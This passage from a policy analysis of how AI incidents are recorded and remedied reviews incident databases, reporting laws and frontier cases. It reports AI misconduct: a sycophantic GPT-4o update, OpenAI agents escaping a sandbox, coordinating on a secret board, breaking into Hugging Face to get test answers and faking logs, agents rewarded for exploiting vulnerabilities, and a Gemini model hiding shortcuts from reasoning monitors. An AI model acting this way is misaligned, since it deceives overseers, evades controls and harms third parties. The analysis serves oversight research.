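| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; AI principles concerned |
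| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

"Actions taken" is the only criterion devoted to the aftermath. The person reporting can choose prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation and add a description. Compensation is listed separately, as an option under the amount of harm. The form has no field for when the firm acted, whether anyone checked the result or whether the failure happened again. The date of the incident is optional, so a valid report may contain neither of the two dates needed to calculate time to remedy.

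Some of the optional items could still help measure learning. If a report includes the steps to reproduce an incident, a tester could repeat them after the firm announces a fix. The version number would show whether a later failure happened in the repaired software. Breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use, is a very crude measure of exposure.

Perset and colleagues intended the form to describe incidents, and say that it gives no guidance on corrective action. They also allow adopters to make more items mandatory, so a country could require the date and the actions taken without departing from the common format.

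### Three studies of what follows an incident

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC. They read through the incidents, listed ten kinds of action based on a sample of 200, and used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to search for each kind in every incident's summary and linked articles. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Who acted most often |
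|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and governments |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies |
| Fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and governments |
| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies |
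| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and governments |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that most responses are symbolic and few lead to reform. They report some kind of reform in 28 percent of incidents, but this must include removals, because design changes, new laws or policies, and discontinuations add up to only 22.5 percent. Taking down one deepfake stops a harm without changing how anyone will act next time. So at most 22.5 percent of incidents have a recorded response that looks like a lasting change, and the share is lower if some incidents had more than one such response.

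Three people checked a sample of 200 incidents. They agreed with one another on 93 percent of the actions, and the model matched their labels on 87 percent. This accuracy is good for common actions but less reassuring for rare ones. Suppose the model finds 87 percent of real discontinuations and wrongly reports a discontinuation in 2 percent of the other incidents. A measured share of 4.4 percent would then mean a true share of about 2.9 percent, and over 40 percent of the reported discontinuations would be errors.

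In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked at who responds to AI incidents. They analysed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports, using the database's own records of who developed and deployed each system. Two of them sorted the victims into groups and cross-checked the labels, though the main text gives no agreement score. They then read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which AIID editors had tagged a response.

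The editors began tagging reports in 2023, hoping to collect official accounts from developers and deployers. Only five of the 163 reports they had tagged were official accounts. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. In these accounts, the firms said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

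Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 percent of all incidents, compared with 29 percent of those with a tagged response. From these shares, about 4 percent of incidents with a single known organisation had a tagged response, compared with 15 percent of those where neither party was known.

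Different people responded to the two groups of incidents, so the comparison doesn't show that known companies are less accountable than unknown ones. Most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and lawmakers. The figures do show that anonymous deepfakes provoke a strong public reaction. There is much stronger evidence for the finding that hardly any company gave a proper account of its own failure.

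The largest study is *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, in which Popchanovska and colleagues combined 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. They took one article for each entry, usually the earliest, and used GPT-5-mini to extract every action reported after the incident and then assign the entry up to five of 32 labels. Investigations were the most common response in all three databases, appearing in 30 to 43 percent of the entries with a labelled response. Restrictions, such as a firm switching off a feature, appeared in 20 to 25 percent of these entries, and denials or evasions in 3 to 4 percent.

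The reliability test measured the overlap between two sets of labels, which is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries had an overlap of 0.66. The model's overlap was 0.76 with one of them and 0.81 with the other, so it was at least as consistent as a human coder. The people and the model had only the names of the labels, not their definitions, so the test shows that they understood the names in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence that they applied the categories as intended.

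### When no response is on record

GPT-5-mini found no response in 2,803 of the 9,705 entries, or 29 percent. This share varies widely between databases, so the overall figure is not a reliable estimate of how often firms and governments ignore AI incidents.

| Database | Entries | No response found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,200 | 64 | 5% |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 260 | 18% |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 | 2,479 | 35% |

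Differences in selection and labelling surely explain at least part of why companies appear seven times as likely to ignore incidents in the OECD monitor as those in the AIID. The monitor includes hazards, which may give companies nothing to respond to, and the model was told to return "No mitigation taken" for any text that did not describe an actual AI incident. The AIID's editors choose their material by hand.

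A response has to clear several hurdles before it shows up in these data. Somebody has to act and make the action public, a journalist has to report it in the article that the researchers use, and the model has to notice it. Let r be the share of incidents that really had a response, and s the chance that a real response shows up. If the model never invents one, then the share of apparently ignored incidents that did have a response is

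r(1 − s) / (1 − rs)

If 80 percent of incidents had a response but a database recorded only half of those responses, two-thirds of the incidents with no recorded response would have had one.

The value of s depends on the kind of response. US law requires carmakers to announce recalls, so s is close to 1 for a vehicle recall. If s is 0.95, the share falls from two-thirds to 17 percent, and the absence of a recall notice is fairly good evidence that there was no recall. Nobody has to announce that a model was retrained, so the absence of a news story about retraining is almost no evidence that it didn't happen. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that most internal fixes don't appear in their data.

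A second language model checked 100 articles and confirmed all 26 cases in which the first had found no response. This shows that those articles didn't mention a response, but one could have come later. The first press report about a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta could not have mentioned NHTSA's investigation, because NHTSA opened it in reaction to that report.

The Tay case shows how much the recorded response to an incident depends on the source. Richards and colleagues describe Microsoft's only response as a blog post promising to keep improving the technology. Xiao and colleagues, working from AIAAIC, list Tay as an example of discontinuation because Microsoft permanently shut it down. A researcher using only the AIID's tagged responses would have missed the shutdown, which was Microsoft's most drastic step.

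The lack of a recorded response can still be informative when similar incidents get different treatment. Richards and colleagues found only one response to harms that governments caused with AI, even though these harms included wrongful arrests. That is a good reason to investigate, especially since arrests attract press coverage, but it doesn't show that police forces changed nothing.

### From an announced response to a working one

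Popchanovska and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating every reported response as a remedy. A response in their data may be only a promise or advice to users, and a press report doesn't establish that anyone carried out the response or that it reduced harm. They leave the question of whether responses prevent similar incidents to later work.

One of their own cases shows that a reported response can be short-lived. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, and told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write them. By February, it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. A database that relied on a January article would record the restriction and never correct the entry.

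The extraction adds to the problem. In the check of 100 articles, 87 percent of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution, which makes responses look more certain than they were. For example, "the company said it had removed the feature" might become "the company removed the feature".

Labels can also refer to the wrong system. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having killed two of his sons, and the model labelled one record of this incident as including a restriction. But the restriction was Apple's suspension of a news summary tool in Britain, which the article also mentioned.

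Even a response that a firm carried out may not have worked. All three studies would count an update like Waymo's for school buses as a response on the day it was announced, and none follows the incidents long enough to show whether the response worked.

### What press databases do well

The great advantage of these databases is their breadth. The 20 newest entries in the OECD's monitor came from at least 12 countries and ranged from exam cheating to border control. Vehicle and device recalls don't cover most of these fields, and an incomplete record is better than none for deciding where to look.

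The reports can also show how different institutions respond to the same incident. In 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. From the AIID's reports, Richards and colleagues reconstructed how parents organised, the school began to teach students about misuse, and the police struggled because nobody could produce the images. The state then committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. A table of response types would not show that the federal bill was older than the publicity, so the incident can at most have revived it.

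The databases also show whom journalists blame. Journalists often blame the driver when a partly automated car crashes, but Richards and colleagues found that when Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists started asking why Tesla was allowed to sell the system at all. This kind of pressure may come before a rule change, and recall records don't contain it.

These strengths are useful for tracing cases but much less so for calculating rates. Nearly all of the AIID's reports are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. Seven of its incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a few editors. The number of incidents in any category could rise or fall because one volunteer's interests changed.

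### Fields that would make learning measurable

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists actions after reporting among the features that designers of incident reporting systems must decide on. A few extra fields in AI incident databases would make a large difference.

| Added field | What it would make possible |
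|---|---|
| Date of the incident, separate from the date of the article | Measuring the time to a response |
| Date and status of each response: announced, in place, or checked by an outsider | Telling promises from remedies |
| Date when someone last looked for a response | Treating unresolved cases as censored |
| Software version before and after the fix | Seeing whether a later failure happened in repaired software |
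| Link to earlier incidents of the same kind | Counting repeats |
| Amount of use | Turning counts into rates |
| Oldest known draft of any new rule | Judging whether the incident caused the rule |

The date of the last check is probably the most useful detail to record, because a blank field can otherwise mean either that nobody responded or that nobody looked. A researcher who has the date knows that an incident still had no known remedy after, say, 200 days, and can include the case in a survival curve.

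The OECD could add some of this with little extra work. Its software already identifies news about responses, which the OECD could attach to the original incident instead of leaving out. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which carry official dates and don't depend on news coverage. For the rest, it could follow a random sample of 200 incidents from its 18,935 entries, each for a year. That would give the share with a confirmed remedy to within about 7 percentage points.

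The fields that only firms can fill are much harder to complete. McGregor says that after eight years, companies have not shared incident data as he had hoped. He attributes this to legal liability, since plaintiffs could use a frank written account of a failure against the company. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Firms that do so may well learn faster, but outsiders would have no way to see it. However, a firm can publish the date of a fix and the version that contains it without explaining the cause of the failure, so database operators should probably ask for those two facts first.

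## How frontier AI incidents have been handled so far

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, sometimes publish the dates and causes of their failures. The United States has no recall system for chatbots, so evidence on these firms comes mostly from their own accounts, court filings and the press.

| Case | First sign | Remedies | Rule change | Later failures of a similar kind |
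|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly flattering GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Testers' doubts before launch on 24 April 2025 | New instructions 27 April; old version restored by 29 April | None found | No clear case |
| Altered instructions for Grok (xAI) | February 2025 | Instructions reversed in February; tighter review promised in May | None found | May and July 2025 |
| Chatbots and self-harm among minors | Lawsuit of October 2024 | Parental controls September 2025 (OpenAI); ban on open-ended chat for minors November 2025 (Character.AI) | California law, October 2025 | Alleged in state suits of 2026 |
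| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | May 2026 | Preventive steps set out on 26 August 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta, dates unclear |

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

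The interim remedy came three days after the rollout began, and the full one after about five. Few product makers could respond that quickly. OpenAI could because it runs the model on its own servers and had an earlier version to return to. Still, five days is a long time for a product this popular. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each used it on two days a week, four days of the faulty version would come to about 570 million person-days of use.

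OpenAI's decision to launch was the weak point. Some expert testers had told the company that the model felt slightly off, but it released the model anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI traced the model's flattery to its training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind that scores well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

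OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let testers' misgivings block a launch even when the metrics look good. The second promise is close to double-loop learning, since it changes the standard of evidence for a release. The sycophancy test appeared in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 that August, where GPT-5 scored 0.052 against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, but this is decent evidence that OpenAI applied the lesson to its next product. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether a tester's misgivings have stopped a launch since.

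### Grok's repeated failures

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change, and its head of engineering said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had again changed the prompt without authorisation, this time by bypassing its code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

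On 8 July, 55 days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, which had restored old instructions and led the bot to echo extremist posts. The update stayed live for 16 hours, despite the monitoring xAI had promised in May.

The May incident repeated the February one even under a narrow definition, since an employee had changed the prompt without approval both times. After the February incident, xAI seems to have fixed the prompt but not the procedure that let an employee change it without approval. The July incident counts as a repeat only under a broader definition, such as any inadequately tested change to the bot's instructions. The measures xAI took after the May incident may have stopped unapproved edits but not bad updates that went through the normal process.

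In January 2026, xAI faced a different problem after users had Grok turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced exposure but left the capability available to them. On 14 January, X said it had blocked all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Grok was doing what users asked, so this incident fits with the earlier failures only in a very broad category, such as features released without enough thought about misuse.

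### Chatbots and self-harm among minors

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, in October 2024. The day she sued, the company described new protections for minors, including a pop-up that points users to a suicide helpline. It ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, 399 days after the lawsuit.

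OpenAI acted faster once it was sued itself. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued the company on 26 August 2025 over his death in April, and it introduced parental controls 34 days later. The Character.AI lawsuit had described a similar danger in another company's product more than 11 months before those controls appeared, which could have given OpenAI reason to start earlier.

The Raine case also shows the limits of OpenAI's remedy for sycophancy. Raine died before the flattering update came out, so when OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, it may have brought back one he had used. The rollback did not address any tendency to validate users that the model had before the update.

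California responded with SB 243, a law signed in October 2025 that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

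The new suits don't by themselves show that the remedies failed, because people often sue months or years after the event. A count of repeat incidents would have to use the dates of the conversations, not the filings. OpenAI has published part of the denominator for the rate of bad responses. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it also published how often the model answered these users badly, by version and age group, outsiders could check whether the rate was falling.

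### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case so far happened while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

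The attack took place in early July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

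OpenAI had chances to notice the behaviour before the break-in. It emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports warning signs weeks before. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months before. If so, more of the delay came from deciding to act on the danger than from detecting it, as with GPT-4o.

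On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, produced with METR and other outside investigators, that included steps to prevent a recurrence, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The outside investigators' involvement makes the account of the cause more credible, but it doesn't show that the steps work. To judge that, one would want to compare the number of attempted escapes per thousand test runs before and after the steps are taken.

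Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They may have checked their own records after reading OpenAI's account. If so, the industry learned that it had a problem, which is useful but not the same as fixing it.

### Which conditions of learning the firms met

The table applies the four conditions of institutional learning to each case.

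| Case | Incident caused the change | Change lowers risk | Reaches beyond the case | Outlasts the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Met, by OpenAI's account | Probably met; the evidence is OpenAI's own test | Met for the test, which OpenAI used on GPT-5 | Cannot be judged |
| Grok | Met, by xAI's account | Not met for faulty instructions in general; cannot be judged for unauthorised edits after May | Not met by July 2025 | Cannot be judged |
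| Self-harm among minors | Probably met, though some protections may predate the suits | Cannot be judged without rates | Partly met; a state law now covers many firms | Met for the law; cannot be judged for the firms |
| Hugging Face | Met for OpenAI's new safeguards | Cannot be judged | Partly met, through a voluntary accord | Too early to judge |

Most of the evidence for the first condition comes from companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. A firm looks more responsible if it presents a change as a lesson from an incident, even if it had already planned the change. The conclusion about Grok is better supported because it rests on later public failures.

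### Duties to report incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and a code of practice adds the deadlines.

| Instrument | Who reports | What | To whom | Within how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
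| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
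| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | The same | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| White House accord | No duty to report incidents among its published deadlines | – | – | – |

The code is voluntary, but firms can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Firms that don't sign it must still report incidents as the Act requires.

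The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of the American laws, and it apparently fell outside them. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena explain that this is because of how the laws define a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

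When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make deception much easier to argue. The last requirement is still the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of the catastrophes the law describes, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But 700 agents joining an unplanned attack is arguably the kind of evidence that should raise anyone's estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe. The official's reading is defensible, but if it's right, the law excludes the near misses that a regulator could learn from with the least harm.

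Reports submitted to California contain little information. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Like the OECD's form, it has no field for when a remedy was made or whether it worked. The EU code is better on this point because it calls for a root-cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

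There are no public figures yet on reports received under SB 53. The emergency office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that it will be an anonymised summary, and the public can't obtain the underlying reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Even a count of zero would be little evidence of safety, because the count would exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

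SB 53 also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that California must still ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

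The break-in changed the politics. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Fortune, 2026), although it had once opposed the law. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The White House accord

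On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models, work with independent auditors and have a board committee review their progress. They also agreed to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

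That wording closely fits the July break-in, and the accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted its part. By the tests for rule changes, there is a fairly strong case that the incident caused the accord. But the accord itself has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed to these in December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

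- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so all six companies could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined a single model. Similarly, NHTSA's defects office completed ten agreed actions but put only three into proper use. The accord will become more informative if the auditors publish their findings and return to check the repairs.

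An earlier federal step is even harder to assess. According to Nolan (2026), the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the main developers in August but kept the rules private. Researchers therefore can't compare the rules with any incidents that prompted them.

### Near misses that developers disclose unasked

Some of the most useful evidence comes from accounts that no law required. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a mistake Google made in a training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Google accidentally included this reasoning when it penalised the model for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of cases in which it took one without mentioning it rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

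Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google's account gives the cause and a rate measured before and after, which is more than most recall filings include, and other developers can use it to avoid the same mistake. It is less clear that Google itself learned from the accident in the strict sense. The company uses the accident to illustrate why it doesn't penalise written reasoning, so it may have confirmed a policy Google already had.

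OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in contains a similar disclosure. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. A better sandbox would not remove a habit that training had reinforced, so this matters to any developer that trains agents the same way.

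Disclosing an incident can expose a company to legal action and scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in the same week the company published its report, and OpenAI also faces a class action. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. Counting disclosed near misses would therefore penalise frank companies, as counting recalls can. However, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, who argues that a firm with a record of reporting incidents and acting on them can use it in court as evidence of due diligence.

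## What a fast-learning institution for frontier AI would require

NHTSA aims to finish the opening stage of a defect investigation in 120 days and usually takes longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's November 2026 release was its fourth AI model in seven weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about ten models in 120 days. Even an investigator who met NHTSA's target would often report on a model that most people had stopped using.

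An institution overseeing frontier AI would have to track types of failure from one model version to the next. It should also require developers to keep a working copy of any version that failed. Investigators could then put the model back in much the same situation a thousand times and count how often it fails, which crash investigators can't do with a wrecked car.

Frontier models also have far more uses than a car or a heart pump. One model may write code, tutor children and summarise patients' records, often inside other companies' products, so a single fault can reach several regulators as complaints that seem unrelated. Only the developer knows how much people use the model for each purpose. The worst failures may have no precedent, so records of past incidents would give little warning of them.

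### Reports of incidents and near misses

California's reporting law apparently did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. An institution that hears only about injuries will learn slowly, because most failures cause none. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

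Suppose a type of failure injures one person a year and causes 300 near misses. An analyst who wants to compare a period with about 12 events before a fix to an equally long period after it would need 24 years of injury data, but only about a month of near-miss data. Near misses can substitute for injuries only if both have the same causes, which somebody has to check.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends that the law at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, so that important reports are not lost among trivial ones. Anyone could report other events voluntarily. The paper's examples of severe events include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", so such a rule would probably cover a case like Hugging Face's.

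Most users won't report problems to a government agency. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent of the time. Companies that build products on a frontier model would therefore have to pass complaints on to its developer and the regulator. It would help to have a single place to report, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from environmental damage to rail accidents and forwards them to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

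### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best-known model for near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), founded in 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for it, but NASA runs it. NASA can't punish pilots or airlines, so people have less to fear from telling it about their mistakes. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system handles a report:

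1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker describes an event that seemed unsafe. The system excludes accidents and crimes.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, judge how serious the event was. They sometimes phone the reporter for details.
3. Staff remove anything that identifies the reporter or the airline.
4. They warn the FAA about urgent hazards, search for similar reports and publish instructive cases in a newsletter.

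In return, a pilot who reports a possible violation gets limited immunity. The FAA may still take action but will not suspend the pilot's licence.

According to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*, ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The main cost is paying experts to read the reports, and this ratio gives an idea of its size. Confidentiality also seems to improve what people write. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter aviation with a similar programme, says crews are more willing to describe their own errors when no penalty follows.

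There is much less evidence on how many accidents the system has prevented. ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. A confidential system therefore needs someone at the regulator who must answer its warnings by a deadline.

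Airlines also leave much of the available information unused. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) describes a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues, who found that US airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses. It also cites research that found crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights.

Copying ASRS has proved difficult. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. There are far fewer frontier AI developers to persuade, but when only half a dozen firms could have had a particular failure, removing the firm's name may not hide which one it was. AI engineers also have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so employment law would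 have to provide their immunity.

### Exposure data

Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's first school-bus fix worked, because they don't know how many stopped buses its cars encountered. Developers hold nearly all the usage data for chatbots and AI agents. They should report how often people used each version of a model in the situations where failures have happened. For a break-in by agents, that might be the number of test runs with a route to the internet. For self-harm, it would be the number of conversations that showed signs of suicidal intent.

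The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes something similar for AI medical devices. Hospitals would pool performance data in shared registries, which could reveal a harmful trend without exposing patients' records or trade secrets.

Reporting exposure would reduce privacy, because a developer has to classify conversations in order to count them. It would also reduce commercial secrecy, because the figures could show rivals where the developer's customers are. The regulator could keep the raw figures confidential and publish only incident rates. But anyone who knows the number of incidents could work out the exposure from the rate, so the regulator would have to round the published rates.

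### Independent investigation of causes

Most of what the public knows about the causes of frontier AI failures comes from the firms responsible. The NTSB is a good model for an alternative. It has no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to cooperate because participants get access to what investigators find. In 2025 the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations, 14 of them urgent.

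This separation from the regulator matters because people avoid reporting their mistakes to someone who may fine them. Wei and Heim found that, for this reason, few reporting systems are meant for both learning and punishment. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad.

A body that investigates AI incidents would need a legal right of access to models, logs and staff, and developers would have to store logs where AI agents can't alter them. The largest cost would be salaries, since AI companies compete for the same specialists. To limit that cost, the body could investigate every severe incident but only a random sample of near misses.

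### Power to impose an interim remedy

An investigator that can only make recommendations may be right for years without effect. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB had urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, such equipment would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

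A regulator therefore needs the power to restrict use while the investigation continues, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Switching off a whole frontier model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it for work unrelated to the fault. A narrower order could remove one capability, such as unsupervised access to outside networks. The regulator will sometimes restrict something harmless, so each order should lapse after perhaps 30 days unless the regulator publishes its reasons for renewing it.

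This power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't retrieve it, even if ordered to. Most checking of these models therefore has to happen before release.

### An outside check of the remedy

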